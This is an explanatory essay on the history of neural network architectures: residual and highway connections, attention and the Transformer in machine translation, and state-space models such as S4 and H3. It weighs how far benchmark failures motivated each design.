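The shortcut idea was already in print. In May 2015, seven months before the residual network, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, introduced layers that compute

$$y = H(x)\,T(x) + x\,\big(1 - T(x)\big)$$

where $T(x)$ is a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1. If the gate is near 0, the layer passes its input straight through, and if it is near 1, the layer behaves like a plain one. The designers start the gates nearly closed, so that an untrained network mostly copies.

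Srivastava and colleagues took the idea from the long short-term memory (LSTM), a network from the 1990s that reads a sequence one item at a time and uses gates to carry information across many steps without loss. They applied these gates to layers instead of time steps. In their fuller paper that July, *Training Very Deep Networks*, they say that their first successful block closely resembled an LSTM "unrolled in time", which they then simplified. The residual block is simpler still. Setting the two gates in the highway formula independently, and fixing both at 1, gives $y = H(x) + x$.

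Srivastava and colleagues compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on the MNIST digits, with roughly equal numbers of parameters. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each kind, to keep poor tuning from putting either at a disadvantage. Plain networks got much worse with depth, and at 100 layers the highway network's training error was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

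He and colleagues called highway networks concurrent with their own work, though they cited the May paper as an earlier report of degradation. They objected that a highway gate can close and block the shortcut, and that nobody had shown accuracy gains from highway networks with over 100 layers. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), He, Zhang and colleagues tested the difference by putting highway-style gates into their 110-layer network. Error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 8.70%, even with the best starting value they found for the gates.

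Their explanation is that small losses on the shortcut multiply. With a clean shortcut, and nothing applied after the addition, the signal at a late block $L$ is the signal at an earlier block $l$ plus everything added in between:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F(x_i)$$

If each shortcut instead passed on 90% of its input, about 0.3% of the original would remain after the 54 blocks of the 110-layer network. The inventors of residual networks ran this test themselves, so the result calls for some caution, but the gap is large and they report the median of five runs.

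Other groups were working on the same problem. *Gradual DropIn of Layers to Train Very Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which appeared a few weeks before the residual network, lists half a dozen earlier attempts, most of them based on better starting weights. Not all of these groups needed ImageNet to notice the problem, because it also occurred with handwritten digits and in speech recognition.

### Changes to the residual connection since 2024

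The residual connection kept its original form for about a decade and became a standard part of large language models, which use the Transformer architecture. The main recent alternative is the hyper-connection, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024. An ordinary residual network has one running signal, to which every block adds. Hyper-connections keep several signals, typically four, and the network learns how to mix them at each layer. *xHC* (2026) gives the motive as the limited amount of information a single signal can carry between layers. Ordinary residual connections were still working well, so this case is closer to Constant's presumptive anomaly than to a failure in use.

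Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek report in *mHC* that when they trained a language model with hyper-connections and 27 billion parameters, its training error jumped at around step 12,000. The learned mixing had broken the clean shortcut and could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times over the full depth of the network. They fixed this by allowing no negative weights and making the weights going into and out of each stream add up to 1. Such mixing averages the streams, so it cannot amplify them at any depth. In practice they compute the constraint approximately, so some amplification remained, but the maximum fell to about 1.6 times. Training took 6.7% longer.

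Benchmark scores would not have revealed this problem either, because the unstable model beat the ordinary residual one on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues report. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the ordinary model scored 43.8%, the unstable one 48.9% and the repaired one 51.0%.

This work has continued in 2026. *Motif 3*, a report on a new language model, describes a further adjustment to keep signals from growing too large in deep networks. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* proposes a way to loosen the DeepSeek constraint without losing stability, and *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* describes training different streams towards different goals.

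### Verdict

The residual network passes the precedence test because He and Sun had reported the failure of deeper networks a year earlier. It also passes the stated motive test, because He and colleagues write that the degradation problem motivated their design. Authors can rewrite an introduction to fit their results, but this team had described the problem and left it unsolved in February 2015, before they had a success to explain. The argument from construction may make the discovery look more orderly than it was. According to Microsoft, the discovery took months of trial and error, and Sun said, "We even didn't believe this single idea could be so significant."

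The shortcuts fit the failure unusually well, since adding them alone reversed the effect of depth. On the counterfactual test, highway networks show that something similar would have appeared without He's team. But Srivastava and colleagues were responding to the same failure, so their work does not show that the idea would have appeared without it. Without ImageNet, researchers would probably still have run into the problem on other data, perhaps later and with less reason to persist.

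A failure therefore did lead to this design, but it counts as a benchmark failure only in a loose sense, because the networks that did badly on ImageNet's pictures were ones that nobody had entered in the contest. The contest itself mattered more for selection and adoption. It gave the plain shortcut a very public win while the gated version had no comparable result, and by 2025 the residual network paper was the most cited scientific article of the century, as Schmidhuber (2025), one of the inventors of highway networks, notes in *Who invented deep residual learning?*

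## Machine translation, attention and the Transformer, 2014 to 2017

Attention, the mechanism that lets a neural network draw on any part of its input, was introduced in 2014 to fix translation networks that did poorly on long sentences. It is one of the better examples of a benchmark failure leading to a new architecture. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, consists largely of attention, but its designers wanted a network that trained faster on the hardware they had. They were not responding to the same failure, since translation scores were already rising when they started work.

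### Translating through a single vector

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it after each item:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th word converted into numbers, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word, and training sets the parameters of $f$. The LSTM, whose gates inspired highway networks, is one kind of recurrent network.

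By 2014 several groups were translating with two recurrent networks joined together. The encoder reads the source sentence, and its last hidden state, a fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), serves as a summary of the sentence. The decoder starts from that summary and writes the translation one word at a time, using the words it has already written. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) at the University of Montreal tested a network whose hidden state had 1,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

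The established systems were phrase-based. They stored a huge table of short phrases with their translations and searched for the best way to fit them together. Researchers usually compared new systems with Moses, an open-source program of this kind.

Researchers compared the two approaches on news sentences from WMT, an annual workshop on machine translation, and scored them with BLEU, a formula from 2002. BLEU counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the machine's translation also occur in a human translation:

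$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\big) \times \big(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\big)^{1/4}$$

Here, $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the machine translation that also appear in the human one, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the machine and human translations. The middle factor penalises short output, because otherwise a system could score well by translating only the words it was likely to get right.

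Suppose the human wrote "the old dog slept by the door" and the machine wrote "the dog slept by the door". All six of the machine's words match, as do four of its five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three four-word sequences. The product of those shares is 0.4, and its fourth root is about 0.80. Because the machine's version is one word shorter than the human's, that figure is multiplied by a penalty of about 0.85, which gives a score of 67 out of 100. For a whole test set, researchers add up the matches from every sentence before calculating the shares.

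BLEU is a rough measure because it gives low scores to good translations whose wording differs from the reference translation. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, a survey from 2015, points out that scores for English to French can't be compared with scores for French to English. Scores also depend on the scoring program. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, gave the best WMT system of 2014 a score of 37.0, while the workshop's website listed it at 35.8. A gap of about a point between two papers may therefore not reflect any difference in translation quality.

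### The trouble with long sentences

In September 2014, Cho and colleagues reported that their network did far worse on long sentences than on short ones. Its BLEU score for English to French was 20.99 on test sentences of 10 to 20 words but 13.92 on the whole test set. Moses scored 32.00 and 33.30 on the same sets, so longer sentences did not lower its score.

One test sentence was about how a state could guarantee access to licensed marijuana while keeping cannabis businesses 1,000 feet away from schools. The network translated it into a French sentence about children's rights and a blood collection company. Unknown words also caused errors, because the network's vocabulary had only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, its score rose to 23.45.

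Cho and colleagues tried a second encoder, which merges neighbouring words step by step until one vector remains, and its score also fell, from 17.50 to 9.97. Both encoders compressed the whole sentence into a fixed-length vector, so the team mainly suspected the vector. That was reasonable, but they had trained both networks only on sentences of up to 30 words, and a network that had never seen a long sentence might well fail on one, however large its vector.

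### Repairs that left the architecture alone

That same month, two groups published fixes that needed no new architecture. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) cut long sentences into clauses before translating them. Their program scores the network's confidence in translating each possible stretch of words, picks the best set of cuts, and joins the translated pieces in their original order. This raised BLEU from 13.92 to 20.86. Even cutting at random places raised it to 16.60, which is good evidence that length itself was part of the problem. But words can't move from one clause to another, which matters less between English and French than between languages with very different word orders.

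Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, was by then at Google, where he and two colleagues trained an LSTM encoder and decoder on source sentences with the word order reversed and the translations unchanged. If the source sentence is "a b c", the encoder reads "c b a", so it has just seen "a" when the decoder has to translate it. Reversal does not change the average distance between a word and its translation, but it puts the first few words very close to theirs, and the team thought this made it easier for training to get started. With reversal, BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6.

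Sutskever and colleagues also reported, to their surprise, that their LSTM had no trouble with long sentences, and they credited this to reversing the source sentences. Their plot of scores by length supports the claim about long sentences, showing no decline on sentences of under 35 words and only a slight one on the longest. There is less support for reversal as the cause. They write that networks trained without it did much worse on long sentences, but the plot shows only their finished system, and they give no breakdown by length for an unreversed one.

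Their network also differed from the Montreal one in summarising each sentence in 8,000 numbers instead of 1,000, and in training on some sentences of more than 100 words. Either difference could have helped it translate long sentences. The team suspected that the Montreal group could have achieved similar gains by reversing its source sentences, but the team did not test this.

### How attention works

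*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) changed the architecture so that the encoder keeps a vector for every word of the source sentence, and the decoder uses all of these vectors each time it produces a word. The encoder also reads the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector reflects the words before and after it.

Suppose the network is translating "the black cat" into "le chat noir", and has written "le". The real vectors have 2,000 numbers each, but two are enough to show the method:

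| Source word | Vector | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.042 |
| black | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.114 |
| cat | (3, 1) | 3 | 0.844 |

The decoder first gives each source word a score for how relevant it is to the next word of the translation. A small network calculates the score from the decoder's current state and the word's vector. The decoder then turns the scores $e_j$ into weights with a function called the softmax:

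$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

For scores of 0, 1 and 3, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Dividing each by their total, 23.80, gives positive weights that add up to 1. Finally, the decoder takes the weighted average of the vectors:

$$0.042\,(1, 0) + 0.114\,(0, 2) + 0.844\,(3, 1) \approx (2.57,\ 1.07)$$

The result is close to the vector for "cat", so the decoder can output "chat". Its state then changes, which changes the scores. If the new scores are 0, 3 and 1, the average becomes (0.38, 1.80), which is close to the vector for "black", so the decoder can output "noir".

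The network learns which words correspond using only pairs of translated sentences. Each step is a smooth function of the numbers before it, so training can adjust the small scoring network together with the rest of the model. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for some test sentences. For "European Economic Area", the decoder skipped ahead to "Area" to write "zone", then worked backwards through the other two words.

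### How much attention helped

Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on English and French, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50.

| Longest training sentences | BLEU without attention | BLEU with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

With more training, the best network reached 28.45, still below Moses at 33.30. But on sentences without unknown words, the network was slightly ahead, by 36.15 to 35.63.

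The scores by sentence length are better evidence that attention repaired this particular failure. Without attention, scores dropped sharply as sentences got longer, but the network with attention, trained on sentences of up to 50 words, showed no drop even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the network without attention turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into "based on his state of health", while the network with attention translated the whole sentence correctly.

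The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of attention, because the new network also read the sentence in both directions. But extra training doesn't explain the gain. The two networks in the 50-word comparison trained for about the same number of hours, and the one with attention made only half as many passes through its training data.

*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), a later paper on English-to-German translation, shows how much attention adds to simpler fixes. Reversing the source words raised BLEU by 1.3 points, dropout added another 1.4, and attention a further 2.8, so reversal had not made attention unnecessary.

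### One failure with several repairs

The table above shows that training on sentences of up to 50 words instead of 30 raised the score of the network without attention by almost 4 points. This was another fix, though nobody presented it as one. There were therefore at least three ways to improve results without changing the architecture, namely using longer training sentences, reversing the source sentences, and translating shorter sentences.

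Cutting sentences into clauses scored nearly as well overall as attention. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues reached 20.86 with it, compared with 21.50 for attention, when both groups trained on sentences of up to 30 words. Attention was well ahead on sentences without unknown words, at 31.44 to 26.46. Those sentences are probably shorter on average, so there is less to gain from cutting them up.

The benchmark had shown where the network failed, but each group explained the failure differently. One explanation was that the vector was too small, so the network should stop relying on a single vector. Another was that the network had seen too few long sentences and needed different data. A third was that words were too far from their translations, and reversing the source would bring some of them closer. All three changes helped, so the failure evidently had several causes, and researchers could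 reasonably respond to it without designing a new architecture.

Attention also did not have the highest scores at first. A single reversed LSTM scored 30.6, more than the best network with attention, and a combination of five scored 34.8, which beat Moses. The comparison was unfair because Google's LSTM was much larger and had a bigger vocabulary, but anyone choosing by score alone in September 2014 would have chosen the reversed LSTM. But attention had the advantage of working when the two languages ordered their words differently. It was also trained together with the rest of the network, and it still improved results after simpler fixes had been applied.

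### Bahdanau's account

In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024, Dzmitry Bahdanau recalled how attention came about, writing that "necessity was the mother of invention". Bahdanau had joined the Montreal translation project as an intern and had distrusted from the start the approach of putting a whole sentence into one vector.

The distrust therefore seems to predate the measurements, much as in Constant's presumptive anomaly. Sutskever and colleagues write that they too were at first convinced their LSTM would fail on long sentences because its memory was limited.

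The email also suggests that attention might have been discovered without this failure. Bahdanau says that Alex Graves, a researcher at Google DeepMind, arrived at the same idea independently and for a completely different reason, and that somebody would soon have found it anyway. Bahdanau was recalling events from years earlier, but people who misremember their own discoveries don't usually understate their own role.

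The general idea behind attention in translation came from a task where nobody was trying to repair a benchmark failure. In 2013, Graves built a network that produced handwriting from typed text, using a similar set of weights to keep track of which letters it was writing. Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that these weights could only move forwards, which suits handwriting but not translation, where the model needs to jump around in the sentence. Sutskever and colleagues called the attention mechanism of Bahdanau and colleagues an "elegant variant" of Graves's.

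### The Transformer

With attention, the decoder no longer depended on a single vector, but the encoder and decoder were still recurrent networks. A recurrent network can't compute its state for the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, which leaves much of a graphics processor's capacity idle. Training on many sentences at the same time helps, but long sentences take up so much memory that only a few fit.

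Eight researchers at Google gave the sequential computation of recurrent networks as their main reason for developing the Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) calls it a "fundamental constraint" and replaces recurrence entirely with attention.

In Bahdanau's network, the decoder attends to the source sentence, whereas in self-attention the words of a sentence attend to one another. Google's announcement of the Transformer (Uszkoreit, 2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to carry information about "bank" forward, word by word, until it reaches "river". With self-attention, the network compares "bank" with every other word directly and can give "river" a large weight, so in one step it can represent "bank" as the side of a river.

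To do this, the network computes three vectors for every word: a query, a key and a value. The score between two words is the query of one multiplied by the key of the other. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the new representation of a word is the weighted average of the values. If the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, a single formula covers the whole sentence:

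$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, which is 64 in the standard model. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would make the softmax's gradients almost disappear, so the model divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Each layer performs this calculation eight times in parallel, with different learned parameters, so that it can track several relationships between words at once. It then passes each word through a small feed-forward network, with residual shortcuts around both steps. A weighted average ignores word order, so the model also adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position.

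A recurrent layer needs on the order of $n \times d^2$ operations, in $n$ successive steps, to process a sentence of $n$ words with $d$ numbers per word. Self-attention needs about $n^2 \times d$ operations, in a number of steps that does not depend on the sentence's length. With the standard model's 512 numbers per word, self-attention needs about 17 times fewer operations than a recurrent layer for a 30-word sentence, but more for a text of over 512 words.

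Vaswani and colleagues also say that networks learn the connection between two distant words more easily when the signal has fewer steps to travel, and that self-attention needs only one. Of the advantages they mention, this is the most closely related to the 2014 failure on long sentences. But they present it as a general principle and don't report that existing translation systems were failing on such sentences.

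### Scores and training cost

The table compares the two sizes of Transformer with the strongest earlier systems. The numbers of arithmetic operations used in training are estimates by Vaswani and colleagues. An ensemble combines several networks.

| System | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Operations to train for German (× 10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system, ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 |
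| ConvS2S, single network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 |
| Transformer, standard | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

The standard model trained in 12 hours on eight graphics processors. For German, it beat every earlier system with about a third as much computation as a single ConvS2S network. For French, it did worse than all the others in the table, and only the large model, which took three and a half days to train, set a record. Speed therefore improved more consistently than quality.

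Recurrent networks were still improving when work on the Transformer began. The score of Google's best single network for German had risen from 24.6 to 26.03 since 2016, and Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, had worked on the design that scored 26.03.

### What the designers say about hardware

Jakob Uszkoreit first proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, according to a note in *Attention Is All You Need*. In the podcast interview *Using AI to Take Bio Farther with Jakob Uszkoreit* (Pande, Uszkoreit and Webb, 2023), he recalls that the work began about two years before publication, with problems from Google's search engine that had a thousand to ten thousand times as much training data as translation. On such data, very crude networks that ignored word order did better than LSTMs.

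A network of this kind can't distinguish "all restaurants nearby except Italian" from "all Italian restaurants except nearby". But it trained 10 to 100 times faster, so it could learn from far more examples in the same time. Slow training also limited Google's first neural translation system, which, as far as Uszkoreit knows, never trained on all the data the company had collected for its phrase-based predecessor. The team wanted a network that could use context and still suit "modern accelerator hardware".

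Google's engineers had encountered the failure behind the Transformer in their own work. The WMT leaderboard did not record it, because BLEU does not measure how long a system took to train or how much data it had to leave out.

Shazeer gives a similar explanation in The Batch's *AI Transformed*. On current hardware, arithmetic takes little time compared with moving data. When a chip multiplies one word's vector by a matrix of parameters, it spends 99% of the time fetching the matrix from memory. A Transformer processes all the words of a sequence together, so it can use each fetched matrix for many words. Shazeer overheard colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention, and joined them. In Patel's 2025 podcast *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he says more generally that "the algorithms are following the hardware".

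These interviews all took place after the Transformer became famous, and Shazeer and Uszkoreit may remember events as simpler than they were. But the same reason appears in the 2017 paper and Google's announcement, written when the designers could have emphasized their scores more.

Translation scores helped shape the Transformer's design during development. At an NVIDIA conference in 2024, Llion Jones, one of its inventors, recalled that the team had started "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get. To their surprise, it got better, which led to the paper's title, "Attention Is All You Need". Without a shared task and a quick way to score it, they could hardly have found out which parts were unnecessary.

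Other researchers were also trying to get rid of recurrence. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) introduced ConvS2S a month before the Transformer came out. ConvS2S uses convolutional layers, which can process all the words at once, and it beat the winner of WMT's 2016 English-to-Romanian contest by 1.9 points. Vaswani and colleagues write that ConvS2S and two earlier networks were also designed to reduce sequential computation. Attention without recurrence had also been tried before. Uszkoreit names an earlier model of that kind, built for a different language task, as one of the Transformer's sources.

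### Verdicts

Attention passes the precedence test only loosely. The paper that documented the failure and the one that introduced attention appeared in the same month, and Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio worked on both. Bahdanau's email suggests that they suspected the problem before the measurements confirmed it. The stated motive is clear, since the attention paper and the email both give the single vector as the reason. The fit is also good, because the decline on long sentences disappeared with attention. On the counterfactual test, Graves's work suggests that attention would have appeared within a year or two even without this failure, though perhaps not first in translation.

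The failure therefore helped lead to the invention of attention, because it confirmed a sceptical intern's suspicion and gave the intern a problem to fix. It had less influence on researchers' choice of attention over other fixes, since simpler ones scored just as well or better at first. Researchers adopted attention over the next three years, and by 2017 the best translation systems all used it.

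The Transformer fails the precedence test because translation scores had not stalled or collapsed before it, and it fails the stated motive test because its designers said their main reason was slow training. It did train faster, but they changed so much at once that their results don't show how much of the gain came from removing recurrence. On the counterfactual test, ConvS2S and the work on search data make it likely that some fast network without recurrence would have replaced the LSTM regardless of the WMT leaderboard. The benchmark did help the team choose among versions of its design, and the Transformer's record score on it gave other researchers a reason to try the model.

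## Recall tests and the alternatives to attention, 2020 to 2026

The Transformer's designers dropped recurrence because it was slow to train. Within a few years, other researchers were trying to replace attention because it took a lot of computation on long inputs, and several of them returned to recurrence with a new kind of network. A broad benchmark of long inputs made one early design the best known, but most of that design predated the benchmark. A few toy recall tasks had more influence on the designs that followed.

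### The cost of attention

Self-attention compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other, so a text of 1,000 tokens requires about a million comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens requires a hundred million. A Transformer that is writing text also keeps the key and value of every earlier token in memory, called the KV cache, because it may use them to produce any later token. In tests at Google for *Long Range Arena*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) found that when the input grew from about 1,000 tokens to 4,000, a standard Transformer used 11 times as much memory and ran at about a sixth of the speed.

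Theorists have asked whether attention can be computed in much less than quadratic time. Keles and colleagues proved that it can't if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH is the conjecture that, roughly, no method can solve the hardest of a family of logic puzzles much faster than trying every combination. But OpenAI refuted SETH in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so the proof no longer rules out faster attention. The refutation doesn't by itself provide a faster method.

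### A state of fixed size

A state-space model summarises everything it has read in a list of numbers, the state, whose length never changes. At each step it updates the state and computes an output:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ is the state, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are grids of numbers that training can adjust. Unlike the recurrent networks of 2014, this one applies no non-linear function when it updates its state, so the contributions of the inputs simply add up:

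$$y_t = CB\,x_t + CAB\,x_{t-1} + CA^2B\,x_{t-2} + \dots$$

This sum is a convolution, which a graphics processor can compute for all positions at once, so the model can train without working through the text one token at a time. When it generates text, it goes back to the recurrence, and each new token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before.

Choosing $A$ is difficult. Suppose the state is a single number and $A$ is 0.9. An input of 1 contributes 0.35 after ten steps, but only 0.00003 after a hundred. If $A$ is 1, inputs don't fade, but the state is just a running total, and nobody can recover the separate inputs from it.

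### Path-X

By 2020 researchers had proposed many more efficient substitutes for standard attention. Each team had tested its own on different tasks, so it was hard to tell which were good. Tay and colleagues assembled the Long Range Arena, six tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The tasks included nested lists of arithmetic operations, film reviews read letter by letter, and photographs read pixel by pixel. Tay and colleagues hoped the results would inspire research on more efficient models.

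The hardest task was Path-X. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels shows two circles among several dashed lines, and the model must decide whether one of the lines connects them. It receives the picture as one row of 16,384 pixels, so neighbouring pixels in a column are 128 steps apart. Tay and colleagues tested a standard Transformer and ten variants. All of them scored between 67% and 77% on a smaller version of 32 by 32 pixels, but none did better than guessing on Path-X.

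A year later, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, a state-space model that scored 88% on Path-X, or 96% in a revised version of the paper. It averaged 86% on the whole benchmark, while every earlier model was below 60%. The paper's introduction mentions that no previous model had beaten random guessing on Path-X. This suggests that the failure led to the design, but doesn't prove it.

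### Where S4 came from

S4 depends on a good choice of $A$, and two of its inventors had helped to find one in *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020), first published in August 2020, three months before the Long Range Arena. *HiPPO* treats memory as curve fitting, summarizing the inputs so far with the polynomial that fits them best. A straight line takes two coefficients and a parabola three, so a state of 64 numbers can describe a polynomial with 64 coefficients. Each new input slightly changes the best-fitting polynomial, and Gu and colleagues derived the values of $A$ and $B$ that make the right adjustment, so these values do not have to be trained.

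The team was responding to a much older failure, the tendency of recurrent networks to forget distant inputs because of vanishing gradients. They wanted a memory with mathematical guarantees. They tested it on handwritten digits fed in one pixel at a time in scrambled order, and it reached 98.3% accuracy, more than a point above the best earlier recurrent network.

HiPPO also had an ancestor, the Legendre memory unit, which dates from 2019 according to *Photometric Redshifts Probability Density Estimation from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses one. The unit fits polynomials to a recent stretch of the input, while the main version of HiPPO fits them to the whole history. Its memory follows the same recurrence as a state-space model, with matrices that researchers usually leave fixed during training, as *Parallelizing Legendre Memory Unit Training* (2021) shows.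 Gu and colleagues trace the unit to spiking neural networks, which imitate biological nerve cells, and this origin has little to do with benchmark rankings.

S4 was faster and used less memory than an earlier model, the linear state-space layer, which had already used HiPPO's matrix. The largest version of the earlier layer tested took up about 13 gigabytes of memory, while S4's equivalent took up 34 megabytes and trained 30 times faster. In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues describe the algorithm behind this saving as their core technical contribution. They also tested how much HiPPO's matrix mattered, though on small photographs instead of Path-X. Models learned their training pictures perfectly whether they started from HiPPO's matrix or a random one, but their scores on new pictures differed by more than 15 points.

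The benchmark had more influence on later models. For instance, *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) presented a successor called S5 by citing its 87.4% average on the Long Range Arena and its 98.5% on Path-X.

### Pretraining instead of a new architecture

Tay and colleagues had left pretraining out of their benchmark to compare architectures without the advantage of extra data, and to let small laboratories run the tests. Models started from random parameters and learned only from the labels. This was a reasonable way to isolate architecture, but the results were a poor guide to how Transformers behave in practice, since nearly all successful language models are first pretrained on text.

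Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, added a pretraining stage that used no outside data. Each model first learned to fill in hidden parts of the task's own training inputs, or to predict the next item in them, and then learned from the labels. The table gives average scores over the six tasks.

| Model | Labels only | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7% | 81.3% |
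| Larger Transformer, newer position encoding | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

With pretraining, the Transformer of the original size went from guessing on Path-X to 88%. The larger one reached 85% even without pretraining, so part of the original failure came from the size and settings of the models tested. To save computation, Amos and colleagues let each block of 4,096 pixels attend only to itself and its neighbours. This was not quite standard attention, but it was still very different from a state-space model. They also checked that longer training on the labels could not explain the gains.

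Pretraining cut S4's lead over the larger Transformer from 12 points to half a point. Much simpler recurrent models did about as well as S4, which suggests that pretraining gave them most of the benefit S4 had gotten from HiPPO's mathematics. S4 kept its efficiency advantage. On a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, Amos and colleagues report scores only for S4, which improved from 68% to 87%.

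A change of training method would have repaired much of the failure, as it would have in 2014, when translation networks handled long sentences badly. This time the benchmark's rules forbade such a change, so contestants could change little except the architecture. Amos and colleagues say that earlier papers cited the Transformer's poor scores as a prime reason for new designs, so the rules probably steered some research towards architecture.

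### Two toy tasks and H3

S4's success did not carry over to language. Researchers compare language models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fu, Dao and colleagues found in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) that a simplified S4 had a perplexity of 24.9 on web text, against 20.6 for a Transformer of the same size.

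Designers can't tell from a difference of 4.3 in perplexity what to change, so Fu and colleagues used two diagnostic tasks from research into how Transformers learn from examples in their input. In the induction head task, a special symbol appears twice, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as A4 B3 C6 and then a letter. If the letter is A, it must answer 4.

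The team designed a new layer, H3, specifically for these tasks. It feeds one small state-space model into another and multiplies the output of each by a signal computed from the current input. Suppose the model has just read A4. The first state-space model keeps the last few inputs, so it still holds A when 4 arrives. Multiplying its output by the signal for 4 lets the 4 into the second state-space model, which holds it for the rest of the text. When A comes up again, another multiplication compares it with what the model has stored and outputs the 4.

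| Model | Induction head | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Same, with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 25% | | |
| Simplified S4 | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

H3 solved both tasks and closed most of the gap on real text. The toy scores did not perfectly predict performance on text, since Gated State Spaces did worse than the simplified S4 on both tasks but slightly better on text. The last column shows versions of H3 and Gated State Spaces in which Fu and colleagues replaced two of the twelve layers with attention. Both hybrids beat the Transformer, but H3's lead over Gated State Spaces fell from 3 points to 0.2, so two ordinary attention layers provided nearly everything the new layer was designed to provide.

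### How much a fixed state can hold

Any model with a fixed state must eventually fail at recall. After A4 B3 C6, it does not know which letter will come next, so it has to be ready for all of them. If two different lists of digits left it in the same state, it would give the same answers for both and get at least one wrong. There are $10^3$ possible lists of three digits, and telling 1,000 possibilities apart takes about 10 bits. For $N$ pairs whose values come from a set of $V$ possibilities,

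$$\text{bits} \geq N \log_2 V$$

Storing a hundred letters, each paired with a digit, takes at least 332 bits for the digits alone. If each value can be any of 8,192 tokens, each pair needs 13 bits, and a thousand pairs need 13,000. Attention avoids the problem because its memory grows with the text.

Real models fall well short of this limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes recurrent layers with several heads working in parallel, each with a state of about 128 by 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each state has room for some 20,000 pairs of 13 bits each, but the guide gives the actual capacity as about 128 pairs.

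This is because such layers store pairs by multiplying each key's vector by its value and adding the results together. Suppose that A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1). Storing the pairs A4 and B3 gives 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3), and multiplying this by the vector for A returns 4. No third direction in the plane is at right angles to both A and B, so C must overlap with at least one of them. If C is (0.6, 0.8), adding C6 changes the state to (7.6, 7.8), and looking up A now returns 7.6. With 128 numbers per key, a layer can store 128 pairs before they start to interfere.

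*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) generalises the trade-off to many designs that use constant compute per token. The HiPPO paper had noted the basic limit much earlier: no fixed-size state can hold a whole history perfectly. But this did not show how much perfect recall mattered for ordinary language, or whether existing models were near the limit.

### Mamba and selective copying

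In selective copying, the model must repeat only the important tokens from a sequence that also contains filler. If the spacing is always the same, a fixed convolution can solve the task using position alone. With random spacing, the model has to select tokens based on their content.

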